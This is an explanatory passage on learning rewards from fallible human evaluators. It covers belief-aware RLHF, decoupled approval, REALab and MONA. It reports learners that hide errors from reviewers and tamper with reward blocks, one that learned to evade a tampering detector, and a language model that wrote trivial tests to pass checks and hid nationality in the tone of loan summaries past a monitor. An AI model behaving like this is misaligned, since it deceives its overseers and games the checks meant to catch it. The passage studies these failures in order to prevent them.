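But suppose that she suspects nine in ten silent logs of hiding a failure, and that CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, for a true reward of 1. She would score the resulting silent log at −4.4, because it looks like a hidden failure. If the agent instead tries to install CUDA with full logging, she can see everything that happens, so her scores average the true value of −2.5. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, which lowers its average true reward by 3.5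 points.

The problem disappears if the evaluator knows exactly which policy she is judging and reasons perfectly about it, because J_obs then equals J. Lang and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic. In this case, the reviewer of the program repairs would give the agent that suppresses errors an average of 5.2 and the one that reports them 7.2, although her scores for single runs would still be wrong. But she would have to change her belief whenever the policy changed. If she holds any fixed belief between 0 and 40 per cent while the agent tries out both options, suppressing errors scores higher.

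### When the designer knows what the evaluator believes

The training program usually has a full record of what the agent did. A designer who also knows what the evaluator believed can credit her score to the behaviour she had in mind. In the repair example, the score of 7.6 belongs to a mixture of 80 per cent full repair and 20 per cent suppressed error. If x is the worth of the first and y the worth of the second:

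0.8x + 0.2y = 7.6

The true values, 10 and −2, satisfy this equation, but so do 7 and 10. A learner that chose the second pair would rate a suppressed error above a real repair, even though the designer described the reviewer's belief perfectly.

A second observation can determine x and y if it leaves her with a different belief. Suppose some clean runs come with a detailed test report, which reduces her suspicion to 5 per cent, and she scores those runs 9.4. Then 0.95x + 0.05y = 9.4, and the only solution to both equations is x = 10 and y = −2.

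Lang and colleagues state the general condition using linear algebra. They write the evaluator's beliefs as a matrix, B, with a row for each set of observations and a column for each sequence of states. Her feedback can't reveal any change to the returns that leaves all her expected values the same. These changes form the kernel of B. The designer can rule out some of them by assuming that returns are sums of rewards for individual states. The changes that remain are the ambiguity, and comparisons determine the true returns (up to a constant) exactly when none remain.

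The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages were on, so the evaluator's choices show only the average value of the two cases. An inferred reward function could therefore assign an arbitrarily high value to success with the messages off, and a learner trained on it would hide errors.

Another example has no such ambiguity. An agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work, and by default the log shows no output for NumPy if it installs correctly. If the evaluator too readily takes missing output as a sign of success, ordinary RLHF teaches the agent to skip NumPy, and if she is too doubtful, it teaches the agent to produce long logs she doesn't want. Her feedback is still enough to recover the true returns, because the only change to them that would leave her expected values the same can't come from rewards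 for individual states.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated evaluators in four versions of these two tasks. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four. RLHF with the correct belief matrix found the best policy in three, but in the fourth, where some ambiguity remained, it produced a policy that hid errors. One of the three successes was also ambiguous in theory, and they attributed it to luck. They also constructed a case in which a reward function that fits the feedback and the belief model perfectly leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would.

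Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to the error in the assumed beliefs. The constant of proportionality can be large when the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish the outcomes. In the repair example, suppose the designer thinks that the reviewer's trust in an ordinary clean run is 85 per cent instead of 80. Solving the two equations then gives a suppressed error a return of −7.7 instead of −2. If the designer thinks the trust is 75 per cent, the return is 0.85. Both values are below the 3 for an honest half-repair, so the agent would still learn to report its failures.

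### What a wrong model of the person costs

Two earlier papers measured how much it matters whether the learner's model of the person is correct. Both studied demonstrations, in which the learner watches someone act and infers what she wants. A learner that misunderstands how her wishes lead to her actions will infer the wrong wishes, and the same problem arises with ratings.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a program could learn a person's biases from data. They simulated twelve demonstrators, two of each of six types, moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One type planned perfectly. The others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, planned around their own future temptation, or were over- or underconfident that their moves would work. One demonstrator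 of each type always chose the action it rated best, while the other was a noisy version that usually chose good actions but sometimes chose worse ones.

A neural network imitated the demonstrator's planning, and the program searched for the rewards that would make the network act as the demonstrator had. Some versions assumed a type of demonstrator, while others learned the planning style, either from 7,000 tasks with known rewards or from the demonstrations alone. The version in the last row of the table replaces the network with an exact planning calculation that assumes the demonstrator plans well. The figures are the average reward earned by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

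| Model of the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assumed noisy but unbiased | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learned, with some known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned, no known rewards | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the bias did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs this benefit. That holds for the demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner led by about 9 points. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner fell far behind, and it earned only 8.7 per cent when the demonstrator was a perfect planner with noise added. The figures therefore support only the narrower conclusion that exact planning works better than a learned bias if the designer already knows that the person rarely chooses at random.

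The version without known rewards also assumed that the demonstrator was nearly rational, because it began with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner. Without that start, and with the planner and rewards trained together, the score was 2.6 per cent. Someone who seeks a reward behaves the same way as someone who avoids its opposite, so the two can't be distinguished from the demonstrations. Everitt and colleagues found the same mirror-image problem for corrupt rewards.

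Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that in the worst case, a nearly correct model of a person can lead to inferred rewards that are far from correct. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions and any model of the person, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose inferred reward parameters are wrong by a large fraction of the greatest possible error.

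The construction is contrived. In the example, the demonstrator matches the model except when the rewards fall in one narrow range, where her preference for almost exactly the action in the data is a billion times stronger. Anyone who knew about this quirk would conclude from that action that the rewards lie in that range, but a learner that doesn't know about it draws a different conclusion.

They then rule out such quirks by assuming that the logarithm of the probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, a curve with a single peak. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Under this assumption:

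average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · D

Here c measures how sharply the curve bends. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the model's, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is averaged over the situations she encounters, so errors about situations she never encounters don't count.

Hong and colleagues also bound D for a person with false beliefs about what her actions do. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in her believed probabilities allows a D of up to 10. This bound is too loose to be a useful prediction, because a model that gives each of the five actions at least a 1 per cent chance can't have a D above 4.6, however wrong it is. The result supports the claim that better models help, but a designer can't use it to decide when a model is good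 enough.

The experiments used three grid layouts, where moves went astray 30 per cent of the time, and three versions of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. In each, the program had to infer one number, such as the position of the pad. The error in the inferred number grew gradually as the simulated demonstrators became more short-sighted or more mistaken about the controls.

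They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. These players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they reached the pad. The learner's model of the players started as a near-perfect pilot. As the model moved step by step towards the imitation, the learner inferred the pad's position more accurately. This is encouraging, but every step in the test made the model more like the real players. A designer who is guessing at a person's biases doesn't know which changes will do that, and may fix one mistake while making another worse.

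### Modelling what evaluators notice

More recent work on biased raters has shifted from studying how people plan to studying what they notice. A model of the evaluator's beliefs can provide the direction of the bias, which the flags in Gaikwad's 2025 analysis did not include.

The belief matrix that Lang and colleagues use is impractical for this, because nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of events inside a computer. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security hole. A human belief model then consists of four things:

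- a list of features
- the strength of each feature in everything the agent could do
- the strength of each feature that the evaluator believes she sees in each observation
- any prior knowledge about how much she might value each feature

The true return is the sum of the real feature strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values that feature. Her score is the same sum, but with the strengths she believes the features had. The designer knows the scores and the model and has to infer how much she values each feature.

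In one of their examples, a person scores code. The table shows the feature strengths she believes each piece has. Piece D also has a vulnerability she misses. The scores are invented for illustration and assume she values the four features at −5, −2, 1 and 4.

| Piece | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
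| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With only pieces A to D, the designer can work out the values of the last three features. The scores contain no information about vulnerabilities, because the evaluator never believed she was looking at one, so a reward function that gives the agent 5 points for every vulnerability fits her feedback perfectly.

Adding piece E, where she does notice the vulnerability, removes the ambiguity. She scores E 5 points lower than D and believes the two differ only in the vulnerability, so she must value a vulnerability at −5. The designer can then work out that D is really worth −1 instead of 4. She still misreads D, but her mistake does no harm because the designer knows about it.

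Suppose a designer wrongly thought that the evaluator had spotted the vulnerability in D. From A to D alone, it would look as if vulnerabilities don't matter to her. With E included, two pieces with supposedly identical features would have scores of 4 and −1, and the best compromise would put a vulnerability at −2.5, half its true weight. The designer could at least tell from the conflicting scores that something in the model is wrong.

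Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity about the true returns. This holds whenever the designer can build the feature strengths of every possible behaviour by adding and subtracting those that the evaluator believes she has seen. Prior knowledge can replace missing observations. In another of their examples, a child scores stories with four features, and the designer needs four stories to find out what she likes. Three are enough if the designer knows that children who enjoy scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

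In practice no one has a list of the features that a person has in mind, so Lang and Forré look for a weaker requirement. One model covers another if, for every set of values the second allows, the first can reproduce both the true returns and the evaluator's scores. If the designer's model is complete and covers the evaluator's true model, every reward function in the designer's model that fits the evaluator's feedback gives the right returns, so the designer doesn't need to know the evaluator's features.

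For example, the designer might list memory errors and leaked passwords separately, while the evaluator thinks only of vulnerabilities in general. The finer model covers hers if her idea of a vulnerability is a fixed weighted sum of the two, both in what the code contains and in what she believes it contains. But the designer then needs more data. If the evaluator has only noticed leaked passwords, her feedback doesn't determine the value of memory errors under the finer model, though it would under her own. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the one it covers.

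They suggest building such models from foundation models, the large neural networks behind current AI systems. A network's internal features might be rich enough that weighted sums of them can represent a person's concepts. They cite evidence from sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They call the proposal preliminary and have not tested it. The evaluator's mistakes may be the hardest part to model, because a network that recognises the vulnerability in piece D also has to represent that she overlooked it.

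### Reading a reward as a message

All these models treat a score as a measure of how much the evaluator values what she thinks she saw. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that people instead use praise and criticism to communicate information about the value of an action, and that this feedback works badly as a reward to maximise.

One example is a toddler, Maria, who is trying to open a box. Her mother smiles, encourages her and then leaves. Maria keeps trying and succeeds. If her goal had been to earn smiles, she should have lost interest when they stopped, as an animal stops visiting a place where there is no more food. Instead, she took the smile to mean that she was on the right track.

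A learner that maximised the smiles could learn to keep trying the box without ever opening it. Suppose the mother stays, smiles at each attempt, and stops smiling once the box is open. In a session with time for ten attempts, a learner that opens the box on the third gets three smiles, while one that never opens it gets ten. Ho and colleagues point out that when people train machines with rewards and punishments, the machines often unlearn what they have learned or pick up behaviour that their trainers fail to notice. TAMER avoids part of this problem because it doesn't add up future marks.

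If feedback is a message, the designer has to work out what the sender meant, and a model of the sender's beliefs covers only part of that. A teacher may praise a mediocre essay because it is better than the student's last one, or criticise a good one because the student can take it. She has no false beliefs about either essay, but a program that treats her feedback as a measure of quality will still be wrong about both.

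Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, argues that no fixed way of interpreting feedback is enough, because any rule the designer writes down may be mistaken, so the learner should be able to revise its interpretation. In the repair example, suppose the reviewer discovers after a thousand runs that the agent has been suppressing errors. A program that stored only her scores has 7.6 on record for each suppressed error. If it also stored what she saw, it can credit those scores to the repairs she thought she was judging. Demski's argument also requires that the rule for reinterpreting old scores be open to correction.

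A learner that is free to reinterpret any feedback can explain away criticism, and if every interpretation is equally plausible, it can't learn anything from feedback. It needs some reason to favour certain interpretations over others.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposes a prior (a set of initial probabilities) that treats feedback as communication, which the person chose so that the learner would understand it. Suppose a trainer wants a robot to fetch one of three blocks, a blue cube, a blue ball or a green cube, and says only "blue". The word describes both the blue cube and the blue ball, but a trainer who wanted the ball could have said "ball", which describes nothing else. If trainers choose each word in proportion to the chance that a literal listener would pick the right block on hearing it, they say "blue" half the time for the blue cube and a third of the time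 for the blue ball. The robot should therefore give the blue cube a 60 per cent chance.

This kind of reasoning helps when a signal is vague, but it doesn't reveal that the sender was mistaken about the facts. The reviewer who gives a clean run 7.6 is sincere and clear, but the repair she is scoring may not have happened, so the learner still needs a model of what she believed.

Rohin Shah, first author of the 2019 experiments on learning biases, replies that a good-enough interpretation of feedback may suffice. The repair example partly supports his view, because the agent still had a reason to report its failures when the belief assumed for the reviewer was off by five percentage points. The bound that Hong and colleagues proved also partly supports it, as long as people's choices respond smoothly to what they want.

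The code example is harder for this view. If the evaluator has never noticed a vulnerability, her scores contain no information about vulnerabilities, and a more accurate model of her beliefs doesn't help. Whether a designer can interpret the scores well enough therefore depends on the data as well as the model. The designer can improve the data by adding a few obvious examples of each kind of failure that evaluators tend to miss, so that they score those failures before the agent learns to hide them.

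## Scoring a separately chosen action to prevent tampering

A learner may be able to raise its rewards by interfering with whatever produces them, which *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls tampering. The paper gives the example of an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. If the assistant gets her hooked on games, her wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, so her ratings go up, although she might not have agreed to this beforehand.

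Ordinary training encourages tampering because the action that tampers also receives the inflated score. A designer can separate the two by having the supervisor score a different, separately chosen action. The learner may still tamper occasionally, but the extra points go to the action the supervisor scores.

Uesato and colleagues built a method called decoupled approval on this idea. Its feedback is approval, the supervisor's judgment of how good it would be to take a certain action in the current situation, including the long-term consequences. As with TAMER, the learner therefore doesn't add up later scores.

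At each step, the learner draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and sends the other, the query, to the supervisor to score. The training program credits her score to the query.

Uesato and colleagues compare decoupling with a learner that describes each action to the supervisor and waits for her score before acting. An action can't corrupt a score given beforehand, but the learner would have to stop at every step. With decoupling, the supervisor can score the separately chosen actions at her own pace.

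The learner can also ask about an action without taking it, whereas in the feedback graphs of Alon and colleagues, a learner sometimes has to take a bad action to find out about a good one.

### Why the extra points cancel

For a policy-gradient learner, the update is:

θ ← θ + η · d · ∇θ log πθ(k)

Here k is the query and d is the score the learner receives. If k were always the action taken, this would be ordinary training.

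Suppose that d is the true approval δ(k) plus an offset c, which can depend on what the learner did but not on what it asked about. The average update is then proportional to:

average of δ(k) · ∇ log π(k) + (average of c) × (average of ∇ log π(k))

The left-hand term is the update from honest scores. The right-hand term is zero because ∇ log π(k) averages to zero, which is also why subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected update.

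The proof needs the two draws to be independent so that the average of c · ∇ log π(k) equals the product of the separate averages. In ordinary training, the query is the taken action, so c is large for exactly the actions that tamper, and the extra points do not cancel.

Suppose a learner can either work, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 but adds 5 points to the score. The decoupled learner in the table is equally likely to work or tamper, and equally likely to query either action.

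| Average score for a query about | Work | Tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Honest scores | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary training | 1 | 5 |
| Decoupled, tampering raises every score | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Decoupled, tampering raises only scores for tampering | 1 | 2.5 |

In the third row, the learner is tampering during half of the queries about each action, so both averages rise by 2.5 and work stays 1 point ahead.

The last row shows how the method can fail. If tampering raises only the scores of queries about tampering, those queries gain 2.5 points on average and queries about work gain nothing. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. The personal assistant might be an example, because a user hooked on games won't rate everything more highly but may well approve of more games.

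Whether training reinforces a self-aggrandizing action depends on how often the learner already takes it. If the learner tampers with probability p, queries about tampering score 5p on average and queries about work score 1. Training therefore discourages tampering when p is below 20 per cent and encourages it above that. With a bonus of 50 points instead of 5, the threshold falls to 2 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work when such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

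Tampering might replace the score instead of adding to it. If it sets every score to 5, the averages under the even policy are 3 for work and 2.5 for tampering. Work still scores higher, but by half as much as when tampering adds to the score. A learner that always tampered would see only fives, so it would learn nothing about which action is better.

Even when the extra points cancel on average, they add noise. In the third row of the table, a query about work scores 1 or 6 and a query about tampering scores 0 or 5, depending on what the learner was doing at the time. The learner needs about 50 queries about each action before the 1-point difference is twice its standard error, whereas one query about each would be enough without the extra points. If the extra points were 50 instead of 5, it would need about 5,000 queries about each.

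### Q-learning needs a correction

In decoupled Q-learning, the learner independently draws the action it takes and the action it queries, but both draws favour the action with the highest estimated score. As long as tampering has the highest estimate, the learner mostly tampers and mostly queries tampering.

Suppose the learner chooses tampering 90 per cent of the time during half of the training, and work 90 per cent of the time during the other half. Tampering adds 5 to every score, as before.

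| | Average score for work | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| While tampering is the favourite | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| While work is the favourite | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| All queries, equal weight | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| All queries, corrected weight | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Work scores 1 point more than tampering in each half. But nine in ten queries about tampering come from the half with inflated scores, compared with one in ten queries about work, so tampering has the higher average overall.

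The correction is a form of importance sampling. The program divides the step size by the probability of the query, so rare queries move the estimates further. Each half of the training then counts equally for both actions, and the averages return to 3.5 and 2.5. A policy-gradient learner doesn't need this correction because ∇ log π(k) equals ∇π(k)/π(k), which already divides by the probability of the query.

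Uesato and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the true differences in approval. They also tested the correction on a task with two actions. One had an approval of 1, and the other had an approval of 0 but added 10 to every score. They ran each algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which the estimates favoured the right action more than 80 per cent of the time. Decoupled Q-learning did so in 98 runs with the correction and 15 without it, while ordinary Q-learning on approval did so in none.

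Without the correction, the estimate for the right action tended to rise slowly, overtake the other, and then suddenly drop. The right action's scores had been inflated because the learner was mostly tampering. Once the learner came to favour the right action, it stopped tampering and those scores fell sharply.

### Experiments in REALab

Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel the learner can't tamper with. Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated 3D world, to remove that protection. A program standing in for the supervisor gives each score by moving one of two blocks, and the learner reads the score from the distance between them. The learner can push or throw the blocks. Moving the block that the program repositions corrupts one reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading in the episode.

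Uesato and colleagues used a task in which the learner collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple, worth 10, is behind a door that opens when the learner stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

The approval scores came from a neural network trained on the true reward. The network could predict how useful an action would be for collecting apples, but it did not penalize touching the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the score the learner read ever differed by more than 10 points from the score the program wrote.

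| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL on the protected true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

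The learner in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate is presumably accidental. The decoupled policy-gradient learner tampered no more often than that.

Most of the improvement over ordinary RL came from switching to approval and ignoring later scores, before decoupling was added. Learners trained on approval without decoupling had no reason to seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across blocks on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed much of this tampering. It made little difference to the policy-gradient learner's return, since the gap between 13.4 and 13.7 is within the variation between runs. Each result averages only two runs.

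The tampering detector in the second row was another neural network, which penalised the learner for suspected tampering and ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50 per cent. It caught every case of tampering by an ordinary learner that had not trained against it. A learner that did train against it evaded it by turning back and forth between the blocks and moving each a little at a time. This learner tampered without triggering the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

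Uesato and colleagues also trained learners to imitate a demonstrator. These learners did well when they received the demonstrator's actions directly, with a return of 14.0. When the program instead encoded each action as a distance between blocks, the return fell to between a quarter and a half of that. The researchers suggest that learners often knocked a block by accident, which shifted every later reading by the same amount. The shift cancels out in approval scores, but it makes an encoded distance correspond to the wrong action.

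In a second REALab task, with good and bad objects to collect, every approval learner tampered in only 1 to 3 per cent of episodes, with or without decoupling. The approval network did penalise tampering in this task, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of decoupling. A clearer comparison comes from 1,000 small, randomly generated tasks in which the corruption was larger than the true rewards. The decoupled policy-gradient learner reached at least 80 per cent of the approver's own true return in all of these tasks, while the version without decoupling did so in 35 per cent of them.

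### What decoupling asks of the supervisor

A supervisor who scores queries mostly has to judge actions that the learner doesn't take, so she never sees what they would have led to. In the experiments, software did the judging instead. Uesato and colleagues assume throughout that the supervisor's approval is accurate, and decoupling doesn't correct any mistaken beliefs she has.

The amount of feedback needed is another obstacle. Each approval learner trained for about 100 million steps. A person scoring one query per second would need more than three years without a break. Asking about larger actions, such as "fetch the red box" instead of a single motor command, would reduce the number of queries. But a larger action combines many small ones and can therefore contain a complete plan for tampering, which makes decoupling more important.

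The convergence proof also covers only a learner that stores a separate estimate for each situation and action. A neural network applies what it learns in one situation to others, and Uesato and colleagues leave open whether it could learn to tamper through this generalization. The REALab blocks don't strictly meet the assumption that the offset is independent of the query. The good results in REALab therefore suggest that the method tolerates some departures from the theory.

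### MONA keeps the approval and drops the query

Later work at Google DeepMind goes back to scoring the action that the learner took. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train the learner on two things:

reward credited to an action = immediate reward + approval

MONA leaves out the rewards from later steps, and the approval supplies the foresight instead. (The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.)

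The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which the learner needs at least two steps to collect undeserved reward. Suppose that each step of a two-step task scores 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering in the first step adds 5 to the score for the second. An ordinary learner learns to tamper first, because tampering and then working scores 0 + 6 = 6, while working twice scores 2. A MONA learner compares only the scores for the first step, so it learns to work.

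If tampering raised the score for the same step, the MONA learner would get 5 for tampering and 1 otherwise, and would learn to tamper. The REALab learners that trained on approval without decoupling had this weakness. Decoupled approval also ignores later scores, so it protects against tampering that raises either the current score or later ones, as long as the points added by tampering don't depend on the query. MONA gives weaker protection, but its supervisor only has to score actions that the learner takes.

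Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. In the two that used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, both methods received exactly the same rewards for each step.

In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but had no instruction to check how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to repeat the same trivial test, such as checking that an empty list produces an empty list, and then write code that always returned an empty list. Its observed reward was higher than the MONA model's, but it did worse on separate, thorough tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

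MONA removes the advantage of trivial tests in the second step, but it doesn't by itself make good tests score higher in the first. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP in 2025 that the scoring model probably favoured thorough tests a little without being told to. He thought this was the main reason the MONA model wrote them, and argued that a human supervisor would also find ten identical tests odd. Without that preference, the outcome would depend on which tests the model tended to write before training.

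In the second task, the model summarised each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers had arranged the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's finances in 70 per cent of cases and their nationality in every case. The rewarded decision earned 1 and the other −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

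The MONA model scored about 0.4 and the ordinary model scored higher. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality gave both models less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same. The ordinary model had learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with concern.

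The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a 4 by 4 grid. The learner earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designer wants one box in the hole. A learner that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both in. The MONA learner, whose approval was based on a policy that pushes in only one box, learned the intended behaviour.

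It also learned this when it started from a policy that always blocked the camera, so MONA did more than keep the learner from discovering the trick. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the learner could plan further ahead without learning to block it. But designers rarely know how many steps the shortest trick takes, so they can't use this result to choose a safe planning horizon.

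### Approval that depends on outcomes

Basing the approval on what happens next can bring back the behavior it was meant to prevent. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model read each summary and make the decision, then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The model in training went back to hinting at nationality, because the frozen copy picked up on the tone. No later reward reached the model directly, but the approval contained the same information.

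They therefore advise basing approval on whether a step looks sensible to the supervisor, not on its observed results. In the safest version, she approves only steps that would help her finish the task herself. At the other extreme, she tries out every plan in the real environment and rewards what worked, which amounts to ordinary training.

A learner can also exploit a supervisor's forecast of where an action will lead. Filan raised this objection with Lindner, attributing it to Richard Ngo, one of the researchers behind decoupled approval. Suppose a learner writes the first paragraph of a book, and the supervisor scores it by imagining how the book will turn out. If she imagines a bestseller and doesn't notice that it would be propaganda, her approval rewards the first step of a harmful long-term plan. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA learner still has an incentive to make its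 current action look promising, but claim it has no incentive to prepare tricks that would raise its later scores.

### What the short horizon costs

A supervisor can't approve of a good move if she doesn't understand it. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

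They reply that MONA can still outperform the supervisor, because judging a move is easier than finding it. A chess player may know how well she would do from any position but tend to play the first decent move she sees. A learner that always picks the move she rates highest will do at least as well as she does, and often better. They prove this for any expert whose approval equals the future reward she would expect if she took over after the move, so if the expert plays perfectly, the learner does too.

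Both results assume exact forecasts and measure performance by the reward in the task. If that reward has a loophole, someone who forecast the reward perfectly would approve the steps that lead to the loophole. The proofs therefore show that ignoring later rewards needn't reduce capability, but not that a human supervisor can supply the foresight the learner lacks while also keeping it from exploiting loopholes. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

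In a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested what happens when the approval is learned and imperfect. Heath first confirmed the original contrast from result files the MONA team had released, without independently repeating the training runs. The ordinary learner blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes in 91.5 per cent of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7 per cent. The MONA learner never exploited the camera and did the intended task in 99.9 per cent.

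For the new experiments, Heath replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The best learner trained this way never exploited the camera, but it did the intended task in only 11.9 per cent of episodes.

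That learner trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original by Heath's count, and most settings had a single run. It failed at nearly everything, so it had little chance of blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes, and the fact that it never did so is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath proposes training for the original number of steps, which would give the learner time to master the task or to learn that blocking the camera increases its reward.

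## Telling the learner that its reward is biased

A designer who knows how the reward is biased could tell the learner, for example by putting a warning in a language model's prompt or explaining the bias to a person. But if the reward and the update rule stay the same, every later reward still favours the scored target.

### What a warning changes

In the aiming task, how long a policy goes on complying with a note to aim at 0 depends on how often it departs from the instruction. Suppose that it chooses between aiming at 0 and aiming at 10, and that a single adjustable number sets the log-odds of aiming at 10. If q is the probability of aiming at 10, the average change in that number per shot is:

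η · q(1 − q) · (0.55 − 0.04)

This is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the policy drifts towards 10 from any starting point except perfect compliance. The table uses a step size η of 0.1.

| Shots aimed at 10 at the start | Shots fired before half are aimed at 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 260 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 |

A warning that makes departures rare buys time, and if training is short that may be enough.

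Knowing more about the scorer can also make things worse. An uninformed learner that starts near 0 must find the scored target by trial and error, but one that knows b can fire at 10 on its first shot. In the program-repair example, an agent that learns that the reviewer only checks for error messages also learns that hiding the message is enough to get full marks.

The risk grows if the device slips by a different amount b in each session and the designer includes a note in the prompt giving b. The designer wants the policy to ignore the note and aim at 0. But aiming at b scores best, so training teaches the policy to read the note and aim at b.

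### Whether policies pursue reward as such

How a policy uses the knowledge that its reward is biased depends on what training has taught it to pursue. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that trained policies are usually poorly described as trying to maximise reward, though textbooks often describe reinforcement learners that way. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He doubts that policy-gradient methods will generally produce such agents.

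In Turner's main example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button changes its behaviour. But training never strengthened thoughts about the button, because they played no part in the actions that earned reward, so Turner sees no reason why the robot should seize the button. A robot that pursues tidy rooms might even avoid it, because pressing it could turn the robot into one that no longer tidies.

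Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce reward optimizers, because training selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies the reward. If a robot earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, a policy that heads for red objects earns as much as one that seeks reward. He also points out that the theorems guaranteeing that training finds the highest-reward policy assume far more exploration than is realistic, since an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

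Turner's argument does little to reassure a designer whose scoring device has slipped. The policy is rewarded when it fires at 10, so it learns to fire at 10 whether or not it pursues hits as such. The difference would show only when the scoring changed. If a technician straightened the device and announced it, a policy that pursued hits would move to 0, while one that had only learned to fire at 10 might keep doing so.

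Several researchers disputed the argument in comments on the essay. One replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first approach. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, added that limited exploration would teach a policy to pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

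Steve Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's claim. In a learner's first examples, completing the task and receiving the reward go together, so the learner may come to pursue either or both. If it comes to pursue the task and is by then intelligent enough to understand its own training, it may avoid the experiences that would teach it to pursue reward.

Lukas Finnveden thought this plausible if the reward is nearly always right and goes badly wrong only in rare situations, such as when the learner seizes control of the reward. He found it less plausible if small errors are everywhere, because a policy that works out what its evaluator will score highest would then do slightly better on almost every task. Byrnes answered that other features of training, such as a penalty on complexity, could outweigh this slight advantage and favour the other policy.

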